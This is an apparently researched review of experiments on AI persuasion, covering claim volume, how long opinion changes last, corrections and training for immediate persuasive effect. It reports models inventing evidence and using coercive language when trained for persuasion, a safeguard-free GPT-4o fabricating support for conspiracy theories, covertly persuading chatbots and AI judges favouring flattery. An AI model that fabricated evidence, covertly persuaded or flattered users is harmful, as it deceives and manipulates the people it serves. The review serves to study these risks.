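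Inaccurate claims could be a cause of the extra persuasion or a by-product. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of well-established ones and start making up plausible ones. To test whether inaccurate claims are a cause, the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this is weak evidence. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive, which is better evidence that the errors are a by-product.

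Whether making a model more persuasive also makes it less accurate depends in part on the method. Among open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training a model to imitate persuasive conversations raised its share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making it less persuasive. So developers can build a persuasive model without giving up accuracy, but they may lose accuracy if they select only for persuasion.

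### AI at human speed

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the importance of volume more directly. The debaters in their study took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In one condition, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed.

When the AI's messages were slower and shorter, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points. Its 4.1-point advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). People's ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. This suggests that volume matters because of the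 information it contains, although slower, shorter messages also change how a conversation feels.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups (R² = 0.89). The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that inaccurate claims helped too. People also barely detected the inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

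The number of claims does not explain everything. Coaching had raised the debaters' claims per conversation by 54%, or about 1.6, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6. The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. If tripling the AI's claims from 12 to 37 adds 4.2 points, one would expect going from 4.6 to 12 to add nearly as much. The debaters must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing more relevant claims, arguing better from the few they made, or being more likeable.

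### Taking the evidence away

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested which features of an AI's conversation matter by removing them one at a time. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with GPT-4 and rated their belief again. In the baseline condition, GPT-4 argued against the theory with reasons and evidence. The table shows how far belief fell in six of the conditions in the first experiment, which had 1,290 participants.

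| Condition | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| People know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| People expect a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| AI has to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last condition differed detectably from the baseline. Without evidence, GPT-4 still told people that the theory was false. It also used more stories and analogies, and more often asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the 9/11 attacks. It tried to build rapport about as much as in the baseline. So the AI kept or increased much of its surface appeal but lost about two thirds of its effect. The remaining 3.8-point drop in belief may overstate the effect of surface appeal, because in a second experiment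 belief fell by 1.4 points among people who discussed something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

The other differences are less informative, because the comparisons could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points. Telling people about the AI's aim might have reduced its effect by as much as 6 points or increased it by as much as 2.5. This is compatible with the British experiment in which a fuller disclosure halved a chatbot's effect. When its replies were kept short, the AI wrote about half as many words and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2, with no sign that it was less persuasive. Costello and colleagues take this as a hint that having the right counterevidence matters more than having a lot of it.

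They acknowledge that the ban on evidence removed several things at once, including specific facts, sources and precision. Chen and colleagues raise a similar objection to experiments of this kind. Forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general, so the missing facts themselves may not explain the loss of persuasion. Conspiracy theories are also claims about what happened, so evidence bears on them directly. An opinion about a car charge depends partly on values, so evidence might make less difference to it.

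### Does conversation make people think?

If facts persuade because people think about them, getting people to respond to an argument might make it more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 3,681 Americans (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025). GPT-4 argued against participants' positions on either immigration or the role of teachers' political views in schools. Some participants read a single generic message, and others read one tailored to their background. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued with them. With a fourth group, GPT-4 used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that uses questions to lead people to their own reasons to change.

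Most of these approaches moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. Conversation was not clearly more effective than the generic message, although the experiments could have detected a difference of about 1.5 points. Motivational interviewing was often the least effective.

Argyle and colleagues had expected the conversations to persuade more because they should increase elaboration. But in Petty and Cacioppo's model, thinking makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive, so the effects could cancel out when the arguments are mixed. Having to reply also doesn't ensure that someone thinks. A participant can type "I see your point" after skimming a paragraph, or think hard about a single message without typing anything. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against conversation as a reliable way to increase persuasion than against elaboration itself, and Argyle and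 colleagues urge similar caution.

Other experiments have found an advantage for conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, talking with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, belief in conspiracy theories fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and 11.8 after a single tailored message, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps conversation helps mainly when it lets the AI make more claims. That would explain the poor results of motivational interviewing, which offered people no new information.

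### Reasons or a cue

One explanation for why more claims persuade more is that people weigh the claims as reasons. If an AI tells Colin about bus fares, air quality and deliveries, each claim may add a little to the case for the car charge. Or a longer list may be more likely to include a claim that matters to him. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of mattering to him, the chance that at least one does is 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37.

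Alternatively, the number of claims may itself be a cue. Ruth may notice that the AI cites a statistic for every point and conclude that its case must be strong, much as the less involved students in the 1984 exam experiment seem to have done. She would then have been persuaded by surface appeal, even though the text consisted almost entirely of facts. Hackenburg and colleagues mention both explanations and say their data cannot distinguish between them.

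The results of Costello and colleagues favour the first explanation, since the effect was not detectably weaker when the AI made a third fewer claims. The people they persuaded also mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, though people often don't know what changed their minds. In data from an earlier experiment, the AI had more effect on people who described themselves as willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. But participants described themselves about 12 days after the conversation, so having changed their minds may have influenced their answers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so people were probably not just impressed by length.

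The main evidence for the second explanation is that accuracy made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to evaluate its claims and think of objections. At 294 words per message, an AI writes about 1,900 words in a typical conversation of six or seven exchanges, and few people would examine 37 claims in that much text.

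But people's insensitivity to accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems that they are responding to a cue. Suppose an AI tells Colin that a similar charge cut traffic in another city by 18%, when the true figure is 6%. He can't tell from the sentence that the figure is wrong, but he can still consider carefully whether the same would happen in his own city, and he is then weighing a reason. To show that he was responding to a cue, researchers would have to find that he was equally impressed by claims that gave him little reason to support the charge even if they were true.

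Other findings fit both explanations. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. People who know little have more to learn from new facts, but they are also less able to judge them. People who said the AI had taught them a lot may have learned something, or may only have been impressed by how much it seemed to know.

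An experiment could test whether people weigh an AI's claims or respond to how many there are by varying the number and strength of the claims independently. Each participant would see either 5 or 25 true claims, either all strong or all weak. If people weigh the claims, 25 weak ones should persuade much less than 25 strong ones, and perhaps less than 5 strong ones. If they respond to the number, 25 weak claims should persuade nearly as well as 25 strong ones. Researchers would also have to vary whether the issue affects the participants, because people it affects may weigh the claims while others count them, and an average over both groups would hide the difference.

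## How long AI persuasion lasts, and whether it survives challenge

If people treat a chatbot's long list of claims as a cue, the elaboration likelihood model predicts that their new opinions will soon fade and won't survive a good objection. If they weigh the claims as reasons, the opinions should last longer and be harder to reverse. Several research teams have contacted people again weeks or months after a conversation with an AI, and one has tried to argue people out of opinions that an AI had just persuaded them to adopt.

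### From one month to ten

The most durable effect so far is on belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed, as in *Just the Facts*, while a control group talked with it about a neutral topic. In their first study, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points out of 100 compared with the control group. Belief did not change detectably over the next two months (an estimated 0.03 points, with a confidence interval of a little over 2 points either way). About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points, about three quarters of its initial size.

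Changes in opinions about politicians seem to fade sooner. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), people talked with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris during the 2024 American presidential campaign. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 people took part, and those who talked with a chatbot for the other side moved about 2 to 4 points towards its candidate. About a third of the effect remained over a month later.

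In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) studied support for letting unauthorised immigrants pay the lower college fees that American states charge their residents. Some participants discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. Of the 5,198 participants, 3,412 answered again five weeks later.

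| Study and subject | Delay | Immediate effect of AI | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024), conspiracy theories | 2 months | 16.8 points | No detectable loss |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), immigration policy | 5 weeks | 0.36 on a five-point scale | 57% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, political issues | 1 month | About 10 points | 36% and 42% |
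| Lin and colleagues, presidential candidates | Over a month | 2 to 4 points | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British policies | Median of 10 months | 12.9 points | 14% |

(The figure of about 10 points follows from the finding that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a written message.)

The length of the delay can't fully explain these differences, since belief in conspiracy theories stayed down for two months while opinions of candidates lost most of their change in little more than one. Perhaps the subject matters, because voters hear about both candidates every day of a campaign, while someone who has accepted an explanation for an odd detail of the 9/11 attacks may hear nothing more about it for a year. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* cites the third of the change in voters' opinions that remained as evidence against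 the view that such shifts are volatile and inconsequential. That seems fair, given how much else the voters must have heard in the meantime, though the effect was small to begin with and two thirds of it had disappeared.

The conspiracy study also gave people more opportunity to think. Participants wrote out their own evidence, and GPT-4 Turbo answered it point by point. Right after the conversation, their belief in 15 widespread conspiracy theories also fell by about 3 points on average, as one would expect if they had connected what they learned with their other beliefs. But the researchers did not vary how much people thought, so they did not test Petty and Cacioppo's explanation, though the result is consistent with it.

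Later evidence on such spillover is mixed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments that began within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI again reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events. One to two months later, belief in other conspiracy theories was lower in only some analyses.

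Chen and colleagues come closest to testing the persistence claim, because their two kinds of message had nearly equal immediate effects. The chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points and the teacher's from 0.349 to 0.196, so 57% of the chatbot's effect and 56% of the teacher's remained. Typing replies to the chatbot's argument did not make the change last noticeably longer than watching the teacher tell his story. The study doesn't separate reason from emotion, because the researchers told the chatbot to build rapport, show vulnerability and acknowledge people's feelings as well as answer objections, and the teacher's story contained a reason for the policy. Whether the chatbot called itself a human or an AI made no detectable difference, either immediately or later.

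A small study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), gives some evidence that a chatbot's effect on moral judgements lasted for two weeks, but very little that it grew. The study used an index of how far people's judgements moved in the direction the chatbot had argued for. The index averaged 0.087 right after the conversation and 0.158 two weeks later. The index for a neutral conversation also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the difference between the two grew only from 0.107 to 0.128. The follow-up analysis covered about 45 people, left out two outliers and gave p = 0.043.

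### Why researchers expected AI's effect to fade faster

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI kept 14% of its persuasive effect, while human persuaders kept only 5%. They had a reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages may have discouraged careful evaluation. They cite Petty and Cacioppo, and Haugtvedt and Petty, for this prediction.

This result counts only weakly against the prediction. The effects could have faded at equal rates, but AI's could also have faded slightly faster. If AI had kept 20% of its effect and humans 25%, about 2.6 points would have remained for AI and 1.8 for humans. Both figures, and the gap between them, are within the reported confidence intervals. We also can't be sure that people thought less about the AI's messages, because they may have thought less about each claim but considered more claims in total. A cleaner test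 would follow people who talked to the slowed-down AI and people who talked to the ordinary one, since only the volume and speed would differ.

In their final experiment, the researchers also tested whether an effect on behaviour lasted. People decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and one with a professional canvasser raised them by 7 pence. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

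It would be a mistake to extrapolate from a follow-up after one month to the effect after ten. Suppose that people keep 42% of an effect each month, the higher of the two figures for GPT-4o. An effect of 12.9 points would then shrink as follows:

after one month: 12.9 × 0.42 ≈ 5.4 points

after ten months: 12.9 × 0.42¹⁰ ≈ 0.002 points

If people kept 36% each month, even less would remain. Even participants who had waited only five months would have kept less than 0.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 1.9 points remained. For 14% to remain after ten months, people would have to keep about 82% each month, assuming a constant rate.

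One explanation is that most of the effect disappears in the first few weeks and the rest fades slowly. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby found this pattern in the effects of newspaper op-eds. Perhaps some people have an argument fresh in their minds when they first answer, and only some of them change their overall view. But the one-month and ten-month figures can't be joined into a single curve, because they come from studies with different models, issues and participants, and people in the later study could take part in several conversations. Researchers could trace the curve by randomly assigning people to a follow-up after one, three or ten months.

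### Four styles of argument for selling kidneys

Most of these chatbots relied heavily on facts, so we can't tell from their results whether emotional messages from an AI fade sooner. Sheen's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, compared styles directly. The first study began with 632 Americans, who rated their attitude to a legal market in kidneys on a nine-point scale. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own view. The others had a short conversation with GPT-3.5, which argued for legalisation in one of four styles: utilitarian arguments about overall welfare, deontological arguments about rights and duties, emotional appeals, or a story.

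All four styles increased support immediately. Sheen asked again after one, seven and eighteen weeks, when 499, 449 and 350 people answered. After seven weeks, only those who had read a story differed significantly from their starting point, and the thesis concludes that only narrative arguments remained effective. The effect sizes give little reason to single them out:

| Style | Change after 7 weeks (d) | p | Change after 18 weeks (d) | p |
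|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 0.22 | 0.045 | 0.24 | 0.055 |
| Utilitarian | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Emotional | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Deontological | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Singling out the narrative arguments is the error Gelman described. Sheen tested whether change over the seven weeks differed between the conditions and found no significant difference (p = 0.77), nor was there one after 18 weeks (p = 0.45). By then, the utilitarian arguments had a marginally larger effect than the narrative ones. The study therefore can't rank the styles by how long their effects last.

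It is also uncertain how much of the overall effect lasted. After 18 weeks, people who had talked to the chatbot averaged 4.27, up from 3.95 at the start (p = 0.012), while the control group barely moved. But Sheen found no significant difference between the two groups' changes after seven weeks (p = 0.20) or eighteen (p = 0.15). An effect of this size could well be real, but the study was too small to establish it.

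The styles also made similar arguments. In the thesis's sample conversations, the story is about Leila, a woman in a mountain village who needs a kidney and cannot legally buy one, and it ends with the point that a regulated market could have saved her. The emotional version combines an appeal to imagine waiting for a transplant that may never come with the claim that legalisation would get organs to patients sooner. The utilitarian version makes the same point about supply in drier language. If a reader remembers mainly that a legal market would shorten the waiting list, it makes little difference whether she got this from Leila's story or the utilitarian version.

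Sheen's second study, which used GPT-4o and covered free trade as well as kidneys, measured what people remembered. Of 867 people, 678 returned a week later. Those who said they remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes slightly more (r = 0.12), but how accurately they recalled an argument was unrelated to the change (r = −0.01). This fits Petty and Cacioppo's view that people's own thoughts about a message matter more than repeating its content, but it could also mean that a general impression was enough. The correlation with vividness accounts for less than 2% of the variation in attitude change, and people may remember a conversation vividly because it changed their minds.

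### Confidence after talking to an AI

People who are confident in an opinion should be slower to give it up when challenged. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a two-wave experiment in which 1,968 people talked to GPT-4. GPT-4 tried to strengthen their views on issues such as housing and immigration, tried to weaken them, or discussed a nonpolitical topic. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that GPT-4 could increase it.

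If this holds generally, an AI can lower people's confidence in their opinions more easily than it can raise it. After a conversation with an AI, Ruth might be less sure that she opposes a new tram line, and more open to the next argument she hears, whichever side it favours. But the experiment concerned views people already held, so it does not show how confident people are in an opinion an AI has just given them. Many participants may also have started out so confident that they had little room to become more so.

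People might hold an opinion more firmly if they produced the arguments for it themselves. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue for or against their own position, most of them with an AI that took the opposite side. People moved further from their original position when they defended it against the AI (d = 0.20) than when they argued the opposing case themselves. Those who argued against their own side with the AI became slightly better at taking other people's perspectives over the next two weeks (d = 0.17). However, this analysis was not preregistered, it measured empathy rather than opinion, and it included only 10 people from the group that wrote essays without an AI.

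### Correcting people whom an AI has misled

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing resistance directly. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. In the first study, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against.

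The researchers then corrected everyone whom the AI had encouraged to believe a theory. These participants read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which could see the whole earlier conversation and its instructions, and which rebutted the first AI's false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second study, which used the standard version of GPT-4o, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level.

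After the correction, people believed the theory less than they had at the start, and Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the persuasion. But a good rebuttal might have lowered their belief even if no AI had first argued for the theory, and the studies did not include a group that received only the correction. The nearest substitute is the group that talked to an AI arguing against the theory, whose belief ended 12.1 points below its starting level in the first study. People who had first heard the case for the theory ended up about 6 points higher than that group, so nearly half of the original 13.6-point increase might have survived the correction. The same calculation for the second study gives almost 10 points out of 11.9.

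These figures are only a rough guide. The correcting AI had to rebut particular false claims, while the other AI could make the best possible case against the theory, and this difference alone could explain the gap. But the figures show why a return to the starting point doesn't prove that persuasion had no lasting effect.

The conditions for correction were also unusually favourable to the truth. The correction came immediately, before people could build on their new belief or forget where it came from. It answered exactly what each person had heard, which a newspaper or a neighbour could rarely do. It also came with a warning that the first AI might have misled them, so people may have sensibly dropped the belief because they no longer trusted its source, which wouldn't show that the opinion was fragile.

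Correcting false claims may work less well against a persuader that misleads with true ones. In the first study, the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favour of a conspiracy theory still raised belief by 10.7 points. The AI could mention suggestive facts and leave out the context, which would leave less to rebut for a correcting AI that looks for false statements.

In the fourth study, the researchers gave the correcting conversation to everyone, including people whom an AI had persuaded to doubt a theory. The conversation reversed the effect of arguments for conspiracy theories but preserved the effect of arguments against them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the sceptical opinions were more resistant. The correcting AI's task was to rebut falsehoods, so it probably gave the sceptics little reason to believe the theory again. A fair comparison would give each group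 an equally strong case against its new opinion.

### An experiment that would test resistance

None of these studies varied the style of an AI's message and then challenged the opinions it produced. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning people to one of three conversations. In the first, the AI would rely on surface appeal (warmth, fluent prose and a cheerful mood) and give few reasons. In the second, it would give reasons and answer the obvious objections. In the third, it would discuss an unrelated topic. Pilot tests would have to establish that the first two changed opinions by the same amount, and that people thought more about what the AI said in the second.

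The researchers would then give each group a strong counterargument, a weak one or none, either on the same day or a month later. People who received no counterargument until after the final survey would show how much of the change persists. Those who received one on the same day would show how much of the change withstands a challenge before the change has had time to fade. Those who received one after a month would show whether they can still defend their new opinion once they have forgotten some of the reasons for it.

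The group that had the irrelevant conversation needs to hear the counterarguments too. Suppose that a strong one on the same day produced these results, which are invented:

| First conversation | Average before the counterargument | Average after it | Effect that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant topic | 50 | 40 | Does not apply |
| Surface appeal | 60 | 42 | 2 points |
| Reasons | 60 | 48 | 8 points |

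The counterargument would leave 80% of the effect of giving reasons but only 20% of the effect of surface appeal. A researcher without the first row would conclude that it had eliminated both effects, because both persuaded groups end up below 50. Comparing reactions to the weak and strong counterarguments would help distinguish thoughtful resistance from stubbornness. The researchers should also keep warnings about the first AI's honesty out of the counterarguments, or vary them separately, so that distrust of the source is not mistaken for a response to reasons.

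An experiment with three conversations, three kinds of challenge and two delays would have 18 groups. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, each group would need about 1,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups. The total would be about 20,000 people, plus replacements for dropouts. That is a large experiment, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had almost four times as many participants.

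## What follows for AI text trained for immediate appeal

Developers who train models to persuade usually score the listener's opinion when the conversation ends, because questioning thousands of people again after a month is slow and expensive. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used such a score with historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. A small language model plays the prosecutor and sends three messages to an AI juror, which reports how likely it is to convict. If that probability rises from 10% to 70%, the reward is 0.6, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Training then makes the model more likely to write as it did in high-scoring trials.

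A rise of 0.6 earns the same reward whether it came from evidence or bluster, and whether or not the juror would change its mind as soon as the defence spoke. The score therefore contains no information about persistence, resistance or ownership. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that also estimates a simulated listener's belief during the conversation and rewards the model for it. This makes the feedback more detailed, but it is still based on immediate reactions.

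But training for immediate effect doesn't necessarily select against lasting effect. It produces fragile opinions only if the texts that work best at first tend to work less well later. Similarly, an examiner who gives no marks for handwriting will get worse handwriting only if writing neatly takes time that candidates could spend earning marks.

### When the better message loses

Suppose that a developer has two messages in favour of the car charge. Each gets part of its effect from argument and part from cues. A month later, half of the argument part remains but only a tenth of the cue part. These numbers are invented:

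| Message | Points from argument | Points from cues | Effect now | Effect after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 10 | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 |

A developer who measures readers' opinions right after they read will keep A and discard B, even though B has nearly twice as much effect a month later.

The example treats the effects of arguments and cues as separate parts that add up, but in practice a cue can also change how much people think. The assumption about retention matters more and is the most contested. B gets 4 more points from arguments and A gets 6 more from cues, so B has the larger effect later only if the share that cues keep is less than two thirds of the share that arguments keep. If cues keep a tenth of their effect and arguments keep half, this condition is easily met, but real differences may be smaller. If arguments kept 99% and cues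 70%, like the involved and uninvolved students in Chaiken's experiment, A would still be slightly ahead, by 7.6 points to 7.3. And when Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a teacher's personal story, the two effects faded at almost the same rate.

The example also assumes that the developer must choose between A and B. A third message with 9 points from argument and 3 from cues would be more persuasive than either, both now and later. Whether selection favours surface appeal depends on how the available drafts differ. If the argument and cue parts vary independently and follow normal distributions, the expected gain from picking the best draft divides between them in proportion to their variances. With a standard deviation of 2 points for the cue part and 1 for the argument part, 80% of the gain comes from cues, and swapping the two values makes it 80% from argument. Nobody seems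 to have measured these variances in persuasive AI text, though the replies that a reward model picked in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* contained more factual claims.

In the Old Bailey experiment, training encouraged the models to invent evidence. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also used more coercive language, such as urging the juror to update its belief. Against a juror whose belief started at 10%, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. When Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 trials, misrepresentation, coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a large shift, but so was logical appeal, and the models were rewarded for all of them alike.

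An invented witness statement is an argument by Petty and Cacioppo's definition, so a human juror who thought it over might stay convinced for years. This suggests that selecting text for immediate effect may produce well-remembered opinions with false grounds, which is a different danger from the one in the traditional view. However, the actual juror was an AI, and coercive phrases may impress people less.

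### Style in people's ratings of models

Most developers train their chatbots on people's choices between answers, which partly reflect style, even though they aren't training them to change opinions. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. After adjusting for length, other formatting, vocabulary and the model that wrote the answer, they found that one standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning. Between evenly matched answers, that means winning about 52.6% of the time instead of 50%. More varied vocabulary went with 17% higher odds, and greater length with 8%.

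These advantages are small, but adjusting for all the measured features together moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.78 between a model's typical answer length and its human rating, though across only ten models.

A preference for style can be reasonable, since a longer answer may be more complete and bold text may help a reader find the main point. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking agreed better with outside tests of ability. They also found that bold text mattered much less when users voted after several exchanges, while varied vocabulary mattered about as much as before. Because users choose whether to continue a conversation, those who vote late may differ from those who vote early, so the weaker effect of bold text may not mean that formatting impresses people only at first.

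Other data show weaker biases. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the answers people chose averaged 956 characters and the ones they rejected 940. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on human feedback greatly amplified a small bias towards length, and argues that correcting one such bias redirects the training pressure to others. If a developer penalises length, for example, the model may flatter users more. Using AI judges instead of people can make these biases worse. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), AI judges favoured answers that flattered or agreed with the user about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

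These studies measured which answer people liked, not whether it changed their minds. Chen and colleagues point out that how persuasive a message seems is rarely correlated with how persuasive it is. So a bias towards bold text doesn't show that bold text changes opinions. Ratings are also a poor guide to whether a text informs its readers. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people rated the AI that argued for a conspiracy theory as more informative than the one that argued against it, and trusted AI more afterwards.

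### Acting before the opinion fades

Even if immediate appeal produces fragile opinions, it can still do harm, because people sometimes act before they return to their earlier views. The donors in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues were no more generous than a control group four and a half months later, but Save the Children had already received their donations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour as well as on attitudes. A campaign that contacts Ruth on the weekend before a referendum on the car charge needs her support to last only until she votes. Before the American midterm elections, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described campaigns experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

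A short conversation with an AI can also affect what people do without giving them a better grasp of the reasons. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) had some of about 4,000 Americans talk with an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances. The AI generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. The advice may still have been good. The AI was also not trying to win anyone over, so the experiment does not directly test text trained for immediate appeal.

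The harm depends on whether people can reverse what they were persuaded to do. A shopper can return a television, and a voter who changes her mind in March can still vote the other way in November. Someone who has signed a contract or given money away has fewer ways to undo it.

### Repeating the message

A persuader can also repeat a message before its effect has gone. Suppose each message adds an effect E, and a share r of any existing effect remains when the next message arrives. The effect right after each message is then:

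first message: E

second message: E + rE

third message: E + rE + r²E

The additions get smaller, and the total approaches a steady level at which each new message only replaces what has faded since the last one. If the steady level is S, then S = rS + E, so:

S = E ÷ (1 − r)

If each monthly message has an effect of 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect remains when the next one arrives, which is close to the rates for GPT-4o after a month, the total eventually settles into a repeating cycle. It reaches 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 16.7 points, just after each message and falls to about 6.7 just before the next.

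Repetition also changes which message is more persuasive. If readers see A or B every month, A's steady level is 2 ÷ 0.5 + 8 ÷ 0.9, or about 12.9 points, and B's is 6 ÷ 0.5 + 2 ÷ 0.9, or about 14.2. B overtakes A after the third message, even if the developer measures opinion immediately each time. A developer who scores the same readers over many conversations therefore has some incentive to choose lasting persuasion, even without scoring it directly.

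The formula cannot be right in general. If people talked to an AI every week and kept 80% of the effect between conversations, which is about 40% a month at a constant rate, the effect would level off at 50 points. Someone who began at 70 would end at 120 on a 100-point scale. In the formula, the tenth conversation adds as much as the first, but later conversations repeat points that people have already accepted or rejected, and those who were easy to persuade have already moved.

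The best test of repetition so far found a much smaller effect than the formula predicts. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

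If each week of covert argument had been as effective as that open conversation, and people had kept 80% of the opinion change from week to week, the formula would give an effect of about 1.5 standard deviations after eight weeks, more than 40 times what the researchers found. The formula matches their result only if each week of covert argument adds about 0.008 standard deviations.

Low exposure probably explains much of the gap. Few people ask a chatbot about economic policy in an ordinary week, so many weeks may have passed without any persuasion. When the topic did come up, the chatbot had to fit its case into an answer about something else, which presumably left less room for the long series of claims that seems to make AI persuasive. Hiding the chatbot's aim is unlikely to be the main reason, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a chatbot's aim made it less persuasive.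 Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation.

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, removed the problem of exposure by having 770 Italians talk to an AI about the same topic, such as climate change, once a week for four weeks. People's conviction in their initial position stayed fairly stable. This also counts against a simple build-up, but less strongly than it may seem, because the website prompted people to look for mistakes in the AI's arguments and the analysis covers only those who completed all four conversations.

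Getting people's attention outside experiments is expensive. When Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered a dollar for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement but only 73 wrote two or more messages. The researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. That comparison assumes that chatbots keep their full experimental effect in the real world, while advertisements keep only 1% of theirs. The median expert they consulted expected advertisements to keep 14%, which would lower their cost to about $7 per persuaded voter. In later experiments by Chen and colleagues, newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, but only among people already taking part in a study.

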